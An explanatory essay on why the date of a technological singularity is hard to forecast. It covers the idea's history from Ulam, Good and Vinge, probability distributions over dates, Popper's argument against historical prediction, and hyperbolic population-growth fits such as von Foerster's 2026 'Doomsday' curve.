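# Predicting the Singularity: Why Its Date Is Hard to Forecast, and Whether Knowing That It Will Happen Tells Us How

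## The singularity and the three questions of whether, when and how

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier rules no longer predict events. Most writers who expect one think that greater-than-human intelligence, usually artificial intelligence (AI), will cause it. An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, a feedback loop in which machines repeatedly design better machines and quickly surpass human ability.

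People have long predicted dates for the singularity, and their predictions vary widely, partly because they disagree about what will happen and partly because they define the word differently. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, says the term is used inconsistently and that researchers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) have largely dropped it. Forecasters now more often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most mental work. Definitions of AGI differ too, and a date for AGI is not a date for the singularity, since a person could expect AGI in 2035 and the singularity decades later or never.

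### Where the word comes from

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" in this sense is a single sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence includes no date or mechanism and no reference to thinking machines.

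The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
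4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He moves quickly from step 3 to step 4. One way to fill in the reasoning is that the machine is a better designer than the humans who built it, so it should be able to build something better than they did, which means something better than itself. Even then, this shows only that improvement *could* continue. An explosion also requires each round to bring a large enough gain in a short enough time, which the definition in step 1 does not guarantee. The steps also don't establish when someone will build the first machine. Good offered a date as a separate guess.

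Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Vinge later recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he read as progress itself becoming so advanced that the situation is unknowable. Vinge thought the fundamental cause would be technology creating something smarter than humans.

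The word's mathematical meaning has caused some confusion. The function 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity because it grows without limit as t approaches 1. The AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, like that of 2^t, which is finite at every date. Vinge never meant that anything would become infinite, and he called that implication probably the greatest weakness of the name.

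### Three claims under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Some of them conflict, since one is accelerating growth and another is the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a simpler division in 1998, in an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organized to examine Vinge's concept critically. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people tend to bundle together. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create an intelligence greater than any human's. Unpredictability is the claim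 that beyond some point we can foresee almost nothing, because the knowledge is impossible to obtain.

Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability can each hold without the other two. Factories that assemble goods molecule by molecule under ordinary human direction could bring Verticality alone. Bostrom expected such technology to make progress very fast by present standards even without superintelligence, and the result (more goods, sooner) is fairly predictable. Walsh expected Superintelligence without Verticality. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but argued that no runaway would follow, and that people might have to program much of it painfully themselves. Unpredictability requires neither rapid progress nor superintelligence. Sandberg's later chapter, *Models of Technological Singularity*, describes a textbook market in which this season's price sets how much producers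 supply next season, which sets the next price. With some settings the system is chaotic, so small errors about the starting point grow exponentially and price forecasts are useless beyond a certain horizon.

Bostrom thought Verticality and Superintelligence could both come true while Unpredictability failed. He was willing to predict, for instance, that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Whether the first two alone would count as a singularity was, he said, a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another. In his reply, Vinge more or less settled it for his own usage. He kept Superintelligence as the core, treated Verticality as a plausible side effect, and weakened Unpredictability to the claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than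 progress before it.

The evidence relevant to predicting a date depends on which meaning of "singularity" is used. Long records of economic or technological growth are relevant to Verticality. As Sandberg notes in the later chapter, they probably can't support or undermine an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to arise from an existing trend.

### Vinge's window and his doubts

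Vinge (1993) gave his best-known forecast in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Because computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and at the end of 2026 four years of his range remain.

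In the same essay, Vinge also considered how the singularity might never happen. At a workshop in August 1992, researchers disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. A minority thought the largest computers of the day had at least a thousandth of that power. The majority accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines of 1992 short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity, and hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required.

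By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. Replying to Hanson's commentators, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that no singularity would come. The analyst cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Under this rule, a computer a million times more powerful gains only twice as much effectiveness as one a thousand times more powerful, and hardware that doubles in power every two years adds the same small amount of effectiveness with each doubling. Vinge did not claim the rule was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". But he suggested watching how programmers built large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they continued to use deterministic engineering, and on the singularity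 if they turned to non-deterministic methods closer to biology. Today's neural networks look much more like the biological approach, since engineers train them instead of specifying them line by line.

In a 2005 talk Vinge (2005) said the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, repeated that judgement and then spent the rest of the talk on the alternatives. They begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams". Ever larger software projects collapse, demand for better chips dries up because nobody can exploit them, and hardware stalls with no physical barrier in sight. By 2040 elderly enthusiasts are wandering around asking where the singularity is. From there he sketched three futures:

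- a "Return to MADness", in which the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War comes back and may end in war;
- a "Golden Age" of peace, a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone;
- a "Wheel of Time", in which civilisation repeatedly falls to disasters and recovers. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age.

In his summary judgement, "most likely non-catastrophic" means only that the scenario is more likely than any other future that people survive. Its probability can still be well under one half if there are several rivals or if catastrophe is likely.

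### Whether, when and how

Suppose instruments show the two sides of a fault moving past each other by a few centimetres a year while the rock between them stays locked. Strain is building up, so a geologist can be nearly certain that the fault will slip, yet have no idea whether it will happen next year or in eighty years. How much damage the earthquake will do is a separate question, which depends on where the rupture starts, how far it runs, what people have built nearby and whether they are asleep at the time. Measuring the strain more precisely would make the geologist more certain that the earthquake will happen, but would add little to what anyone knows about the damage.

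The same three questions apply to a singularity: whether it will ever happen, when it will happen, and how. The
question of how covers the form it would take, including the route that leads there (machine learning, say, or the simulation of a human brain), the order in which abilities appear, the speed, and the effects. Writers on the subject discuss speed in terms of takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and far superhuman AI. In a 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and may have no agreed beginning or end, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and give no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake.

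People are often more certain about one of these questions than another. In a passage quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom compared humanity before an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, with little idea when it will go off. Hanson drew a similar distinction when he disagreed with Vinge in 1998. He granted that it is hard to place limits on what our descendants will be able to do, and in Hanson (1998), *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued, he moved the argument to timing. Vinge was surer of the event than of the process that would produce it.

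Some claims that look like forecasts do not directly answer any of the three questions. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, Vinge once described his view as very narrow. He said that *if* we ever succeed in making machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to machines that are smarter. Because this claim is conditional, even someone who thinks human-level machines are impossible could accept it.

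### What a forecast of a date contains

A careful forecast of an uncertain event spreads probability over many dates. Here is an invented one:

| By the end of | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers later dates and never. The median date is 2040, meaning the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened by the end of that year. Newspapers tend to report this as "expert predicts singularity in 2040", which is a much bolder claim. The forecast adds 35 percentage points over the ten years between 2030 and 2040, so the chance that the event happens in 2040 is about 3.5%.

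A median also doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Two people can both give a median of 2040 when one is nearly sure the singularity will come between 2035 and 2045 and the other would not be surprised by 2030 or 2150. If it hasn't come by the end of 2045, that would be strong evidence against the first forecast but only weak evidence against the second.

A forecaster's median date can also move later even if they haven't changed their mind. Suppose they give the singularity a 15% chance of happening by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the 15% is ruled out and the remaining 85% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance by 2040 falls to 35/85, or about 41%, and the median moves to roughly 2046. A date that keeps moving later may mean that the forecaster is making excuses, but some of that movement comes from this rescaling.

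Doubt about whether the singularity will happen also affects forecasts of when. Someone might give it a 60% chance of ever happening and, assuming it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2040. Their overall chance by 2040 is then 30%, and their overall median date is much later. Someone who gives it a 40% chance of ever happening has no median date, because their overall probability never reaches 50%. Surveys that ask people to assume the singularity will happen therefore produce earlier dates than surveys that do not, even from the same people.

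Vinge's window is hard to read in these terms. He attached no number to "surprised", which might mean one chance in twenty or one in four. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event occurred after 2030, which, taken literally, leaves open how surprised he would be if it never occurred.

When forecasts are stated as numerical probabilities, we can check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the events occur. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Checking calibration requires many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a single event a 50% chance of happening by 2040, the outcome cannot show whether 50% was the right figure.

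A base rate is how often a certain kind of event happens, or how often a certain kind of forecast comes true. The past cases used to calculate it are called the reference class. If a geological fault has slipped five times in the past thousand years, the base rate is one slip in 200 years, or about 0.5% a year, and the chance of at least one slip in the next thirty years is about 14%. A geologist might adjust that figure for the strain now in the rock, but it is a sensible starting point. No singularity has happened before, so a forecaster who wants a base rate must first decide what kind of event it resembles.

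## Why theory does not yield a date

Astronomers can date a solar eclipse centuries in advance because they know where the Sun, Moon and Earth are now and which laws govern their motion. If forecasters had laws like these for technology, they could calculate the date of the singularity instead of relying on base rates and surveys. Nobody has such laws, and there are several general arguments that nobody will find them. The most famous is from the philosopher Karl Popper, but a simpler and bigger obstacle to dating the singularity is that nobody knows how many discoveries are still needed.

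### Predicting what nobody knows yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories that claim to find the laws of history and predict its course from them. His main example was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument from Popper's preface, which runs roughly as follows:

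1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the historicists' basic aim is misguided.

The argument depends on step 2. Popper defended it briefly by saying that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof and said he had given a formal one elsewhere. A blog post, Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the proof's conclusion that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that tried would have to do all the work of reaching the result, so its answer would come too late to be a prediction. McDonough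 illustrates step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming of his day but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar point in *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. To explain what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a round object that turns on an axle. Any attempt to predict the wheel would therefore have been "to invent the wheel", as The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* puts MacIntyre's conclusion. By the same reasoning, someone who could describe every discovery still needed for AGI, in enough detail to say how long each would take, would already have made most of them.

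This is a good argument against foreseeing a discovery in detail, but people can sometimes foresee the outline. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The essay also objects that Popper gets his conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge we don't have now, then of course we don't have it now, but this does not show how much of the science of 2100 we are unable to guess. The essay accepts that history will probably depend on things nobody knows today, but criticizes Popper for trying to establish this by logic alone.

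A more important reply, for dates, is that a forecaster can estimate how often discoveries happen without knowing what they will be. A patent office, for example, can estimate how many applications it will receive next year and hire examiners to match, even though it can't describe the inventions. Some technologies do improve at a predictable pace. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) repeats other researchers' finding that technological progress can be forecast, with an error that grows the further ahead one looks.

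Popper accepted that economists can sometimes predict what will happen under specified conditions, and he aimed his argument at sweeping predictions about whole epochs. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) rejects three other arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle. One of Lohse's examples is the Schelling model, a simulation of households that mildly prefer not to have too many neighbours of another type. The modeller can't deduce the segregated neighbourhoods that result, but can run the simulation and see them before anything similar happens in a real town. That works because the modeller knows the rules the households follow, whereas nobody knows the equivalent rules for AI research.

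Many inventions combine existing technologies, so a forecaster can try to guess which ones someone will combine next. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) calls an innovation a "suspense" if people predicted the combination and a "surprise" if nobody expected it. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) explains why these guesses get harder further into the future. Next year's technologies will partly combine today's, but those of the year after will partly combine next year's. A forecaster looking twenty years ahead therefore has to predict each year's technologies partly from predictions about earlier years.

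Even a reliable rate of discovery is not enough to predict when a particular discovery will be made. For example, no one can use the patent office's estimate to predict when a cure for Alzheimer's disease will be among the applications without also knowing how many discoveries the cure still requires.

### An unknown number of steps

Suppose AGI requires several more discoveries, one after another. Each takes a random length of time with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the usual measure of spread). Call the number of discoveries N, and assume that the waiting times don't depend on one another or on N. The variance of the total time, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

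Var(total) = E[N]σ² + Var(N)μ²

where E[N] is the mean of N. If there are exactly n steps, the total has mean nμ and variance nσ². Averaging that variance over the possible values of n gives E[N]σ², which is the uncertainty about how long the steps take. But the mean nμ also changes with n, and this adds Var(N)μ², the uncertainty about how many steps there are.

In an invented example, each waiting time is exponential with a mean of 8 years, so the chance of a discovery in the coming year is the same however long people have been looking. For exponential waiting times σ equals μ, so σ is also 8 years. If a forecaster knows there are five steps, the mean total is 40 years, the variance is 5 × 64 = 320, and the standard deviation is about 18 years.

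Now suppose the number of steps is either two or eight, with equal probability. The mean number is still five, so the mean total is still 40 years. But the number is always three away from its mean, so its variance is 9. The variance of the total rises to 320 + 9 × 64 = 896, and its standard deviation rises to about 30 years.

| | Five steps | Two or eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total time | 40 years | 40 years |
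| Standard deviation | 18 years | 30 years |
| Chance of finishing within 10 years | 1% | 18% |
| Chance of still waiting after 80 years | 3% | 11% |

The means are equal, but AGI within ten years is about twenty times likelier in the second column.

Measuring the pace of research more precisely would not help much. If every step took exactly 8 years, the total would still be either 16 or 64 years, depending on whether there are two steps or eight, and the standard deviation would be 24 years. This is why the reply to Popper about rates is only a partial answer.

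Laboratories can, however, work on several problems at once. If all five discoveries could proceed in parallel from the start, the average wait would be about 18 years instead of 40. AI systems that help with research might also shorten the later steps. But the formula assumes that delays are independent, so slow and fast steps tend to cancel out. A war or a collapse in funding could slow every step together, making the total more uncertain. Researchers also may not learn that a step exists until they have finished the one before it.

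Some forecasters try to list the steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that must all happen by 2043 for AI to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. It gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probabilities range from 16% for getting the running cost below $25 an hour to 95% for avoiding a severe economic depression, and their product is 0.4%.

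"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. It argues that its steps are general enough to cover many ways of building AGI, and that it raises a step's probability where success at earlier steps would make that step more likely. This defence is reasonable for chips and electricity, which engineers understand well. It is much less convincing for the first step, inventing the algorithms, because nobody knows how many ideas are still undiscovered. The paper covers all of them with a single estimate of 60% and the comment "Hard to say".

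### No agreed sign of approach

Tunnellers can measure how much rock is left, though they may not know how hard it is. A similar measure of the work remaining before AGI would let forecasters correct their estimates as research progressed, even if they began with no idea how many discoveries it needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that we should not expect a clear sign that AGI is close. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two other people in the room, who were secretly working with the experimenters, ignored it, only 10% did. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm not only informs people about a fire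 but also lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He saw several reasons why AGI would come without an equivalent. Experts can be wrong about an imminent breakthrough, as when Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Progress depends on what the best-informed researchers know, and most of their colleagues know less. People also tend to judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have, while whoever solves it may have better ones.

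Yudkowsky described asking a panel of researchers, who were confident that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one chose a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The prediction barely held, since programs reached about 90% during 2019.

Yudkowsky concluded that people would probably remain about as uncertain as they were until very close to the end. He was not arguing that AGI was near.

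As a claim about how people behave, this looks weaker than it did in 2017. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, questioned the analogy in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) and argued that people can act on a danger without a single decisive signal. Thousands of people, including many who build advanced AI, have since called publicly for action on it without waiting for an agreed alarm.

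It has held up better as a claim about forecasting. Researchers now track AI progress in many ways, and some of the trends are regular. But nobody knows what score on any current test corresponds to AGI. A cook can use a thermometer to judge how close water is to boiling only because the cook knows that water boils at 100°C. Without a similar threshold for AGI, a trend can show that AI is improving quickly without showing how far it has to go.

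### The date depends on what counts as the event

Theory does not yield a date partly because forecasters often have no precise target. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) contrasts forecasts of human-level AI with the successful prediction of when a computer would beat the best human at chess. Chess players have an accepted numerical rating, so a forecaster could plot the ratings of programs and extend the line. Human-level AI had no accepted measure, and intelligence is hard to define even in people.

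Different definitions can give very different dates even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Multiplying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities in order gives the chance that each stage will be complete by 2043:

| What must have happened by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone has invented the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can also learn faster than humans | 24% |
| The work of one human also costs under $25 an hour to run | 3.8% |
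| Cheap, capable robots are also available | 2.3% |
| Companies have also built enough chips and power plants | 1.1% |
| Regulation, chosen delay, war, pandemic or depression has not derailed progress | 0.4% |

The median date is before 2043 if AGI means only that the algorithms exist, and much later if it means the whole list. Someone who heard both dates without the definitions would think they came from an optimist and a sceptic. Under the full definition, self-driving vehicles could eliminate every driving job, and language models could read and write as well as people, without either counting as transformative AGI. Rewording the question also moves survey respondents' dates by decades.

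Some disagreements remain even when people share a definition. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical. Everyone involved has to make assumptions about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how we would recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall.

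Fisher and Severini describe this last question in terms of bottlenecks and innovations. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, but if innovations grow faster, each makes the next easier and the result is a singularity. This explains how two well-informed people can disagree about the direction of technology, but it includes no unit of time, so even someone certain that innovations will grow faster has to get the date from somewhere else.

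Fisher and Severini go too far in saying that the answers to these questions are "not liable to scientific proof". Nobody can prove which path technology will take over the next century, but people can test particular predictions, as Fisher and Severini do themselves. They discuss Theodore Modis, a critic of singularity forecasts who relies on S-curves (growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off). In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72%. Use in the United States is now around 92% and still rising. Modis had warned that his figure was only notional, but the error is still evidence against treating an S-curve as a law.

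### Forecasts that change the date

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about technology can change the outcome, because the people who control the outcome can read it. McDonough gives the example of Marx, whose forecast of revolution may have helped to prevent it. By publishing an account of capitalism's internal flaws, Marx told capitalists what they would need to change to avoid a revolution.

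A forecast can also help make itself true. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing along a smooth curve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the curve predicted the industry's progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it for its official roadmap. From then on, the curve was partly a schedule that chipmakers worked to meet.

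Fisher and Severini think something similar could happen with AGI. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage, they have a strong reason to race. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Vinge had already mentioned this competitive pressure in his 1993 essay.

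Believing that advanced AI is inevitable could plausibly bring its date forward, but they do not measure this effect. A company might build advanced AI because customers pay for it, whatever its managers think about inevitability, and then the belief would change the date very little. Forecasts of an early date can also alarm people into slowing development.

A public forecast can be correct even if it affects the outcome. Suppose that if everyone believes the event will happen at date *d*, it happens at date *f(d)*. The forecast is then accurate if *f(d) = d*. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such a forecast can exist, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and stays within limits. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

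If the reaction to a forecast is sudden, there may be no date that stays correct once it is published. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2032 unless someone intervenes, and a government will impose a ten-year delay if the accepted forecast is earlier than 2035. If forecasters give any date before 2035, the government acts and AGI arrives in 2042. If they give 2035 or later, the government does nothing and AGI arrives in 2032, so no date they publish can be right.

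There are now concrete proposals to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

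The waiting rule alone would have a modest effect. If AGI were five such models away, the waits would delay it by 300 to 450 days. Blocking a training run could delay it much longer, depending on how long the block lasted and whether developers in other countries continued.

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for decisions like these. They gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing transformative AGI before 2043, because they expected governments to act as people began to fear for their jobs and security. They put the chance of a delay caused by AI itself at 10%, partly because a very capable system might advise people to slow down. Both figures are guesses about politics and human choices, so better knowledge of computer hardware would do little to improve them.

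Two of MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability matter more here than his example of the wheel. One is that people cannot predict some of their own future actions. A legislator who has not decided how to vote on a pacing bill cannot predict that vote. The other is that social life resembles a game in which the best move depends on what the other players do. A company may be willing to wait 90 days only if it expects its rivals to wait too, while the rivals are trying to predict what it will do.

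## Dates computed from growth curves

Forecasters can compute a date without knowing which discoveries are still to come. They measure something that has been growing for a long time, such as the world's population or economic output, fit a curve to the measurements and extend it. Some curves reach infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Others keep rising but never reach infinity, so the forecaster has to choose which value counts as the Singularity.

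### How a curve gives a date

Suppose a population N grows in proportion to its size:

dN/dt = aN

The growth rate a is the same every year, so the population after t years is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting population. At 2% a year the population doubles about every 35 years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the population:

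dN/dt = aN²

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N instead of N. The rate of change of 1/N is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −a. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and anything that does that reaches zero on a definite date. Call the date t₀. Then 1/N = a(t₀ − t), or

N = C/(t₀ − t), where C = 1/a

and N becomes infinite at t₀. If 64 years remain, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that 16, then 8, and so on, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into the 64 years. The curve is a hyperbola, and growth of this kind is hyperbolic. The power doesn't have to be exactly 2. Any equation dN/dt = aN^(1+B) with B above zero leads to infinity in a finite time.

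Two measurements are enough to determine the simple hyperbola. The world had about 1.65 billion people in 1900 and 3.03 billion in 1960. With N in billions, 1/N fell from 0.606 to 0.330 over those 60 years, or about 0.0046 a year. At that rate 1/N reaches zero about 72 years after 1960, so t₀ is about 2032. If the true population in 1900 was 5% lower, the date moves to about 2024, and if it was 5% higher, to about 2040. Nobody counted the whole world in 1900, so an error of 5% is quite possible.

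The American historian Henry Adams made a similar calculation in 1909. As Fisher and Severini recount, he drew a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, extended it to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would lead to an electrical phase of about 17 years and then a last one of about 4, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

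Adams's rule gives different answers in different units. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the square root of 3,600 months, the same period, is 60 months, or 5 years.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article for the journal *Science*, worked out the most famous date of this kind. They began with how animals compete. As most populations grow, their members compete for food and are easier for predators to find, so growth per head falls and the population levels off. People can communicate, however, and von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a large human population might act like a single player in a game against nature. Extra people would then make the whole group better at surviving. They assumed that growth per head rises with N^(1/k), which gives the curve

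N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ almost to their own day, leaving out any that seemed to have been copied from another source. A least-squares fit, which makes the squared errors as small as possible in total, gave these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

Since k is almost 1, this is very nearly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

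The article says only that population will approach infinity on that day if it keeps growing as it had for two thousand years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* said that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen and was using the equation to draw attention to a warning. Von Foerster's article argued that technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a birth control system that would hold the average family to just above two children.

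Von Foerster and his colleagues took the precision of the date more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population estimates he could have had, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that their own estimate was good to within about 10. Most of this apparent convergence comes from the date getting nearer. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors are each about a quarter of the time then remaining, and the error claimed for 1960 is still about 15%.

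They also reassured readers that the extrapolation went only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in calendar years, but the population on their curve doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the remaining 4%.

In March 1961, *Science* published letters by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) under the title *Doomsday*, with a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. The argument with demographers continued for decades. Demographers project population from births and deaths, usually separately for each age group and region, and they expected it to stabilise. The natural scientists fitted a curve directly to total population and stressed that people can work together to enlarge their resources. For a long time the natural scientists seemed to be winning. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1975 follow-up in *Science* called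 "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own 1987 follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The table compares the 1960 curve's mid-year values with the actual figures. The actual figures up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), and the last one comes from Yakovenko.

| Year | On the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
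|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. World population growth had already peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1968 and then declined, while on the model's curve it should have reached 2.5% by 1987 and kept rising. Population was above the curve when growth began to slow, so the total took another quarter of a century to fall below it. In 1987, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well.

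The world had roughly 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, if population has kept growing by about 70 million a year since 2023.

### Refitting the population curve

Johansen and Sornette tried again with population figures up to 1998, and added world output and several stock-market indices. When they fitted the population curve directly, they found many solutions whose errors differed by no more than a few per cent, which gave them no good reason to choose one. So they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, and the curve captured the acceleration each time. When they left the date free, the best fit was 2078. On the web page *End of the world in 2026?*, readers can adjust the 1960 curve, and setting t₀ to 2100 and k to 1.17 also produces a reasonable fit.

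To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches. This gave a best date of 2056 and a second solution at 2079. They then repeated the fit on seven versions of the data, each with a few points added or removed. One version, which stopped in 1970, gave a clearly different answer. They used the others to report a date of 2052 ± 10 years.

Their range begins in 2042, after the 1960 range ends in 2032, even though both fits describe world population since about the year 0. The stated margins of error show how far the date moves if the chosen formula is right and the data are slightly off, but they do not allow for choosing a different formula.

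Johansen and Sornette fitted a curve to the Dow Jones share index, which stood at about 11,000 in early 2000. They predicted from it that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. The forecast was fairly good for one made so far ahead, but steady growth of a little over 5% a year, which leads to no singularity, would have produced the same rise.

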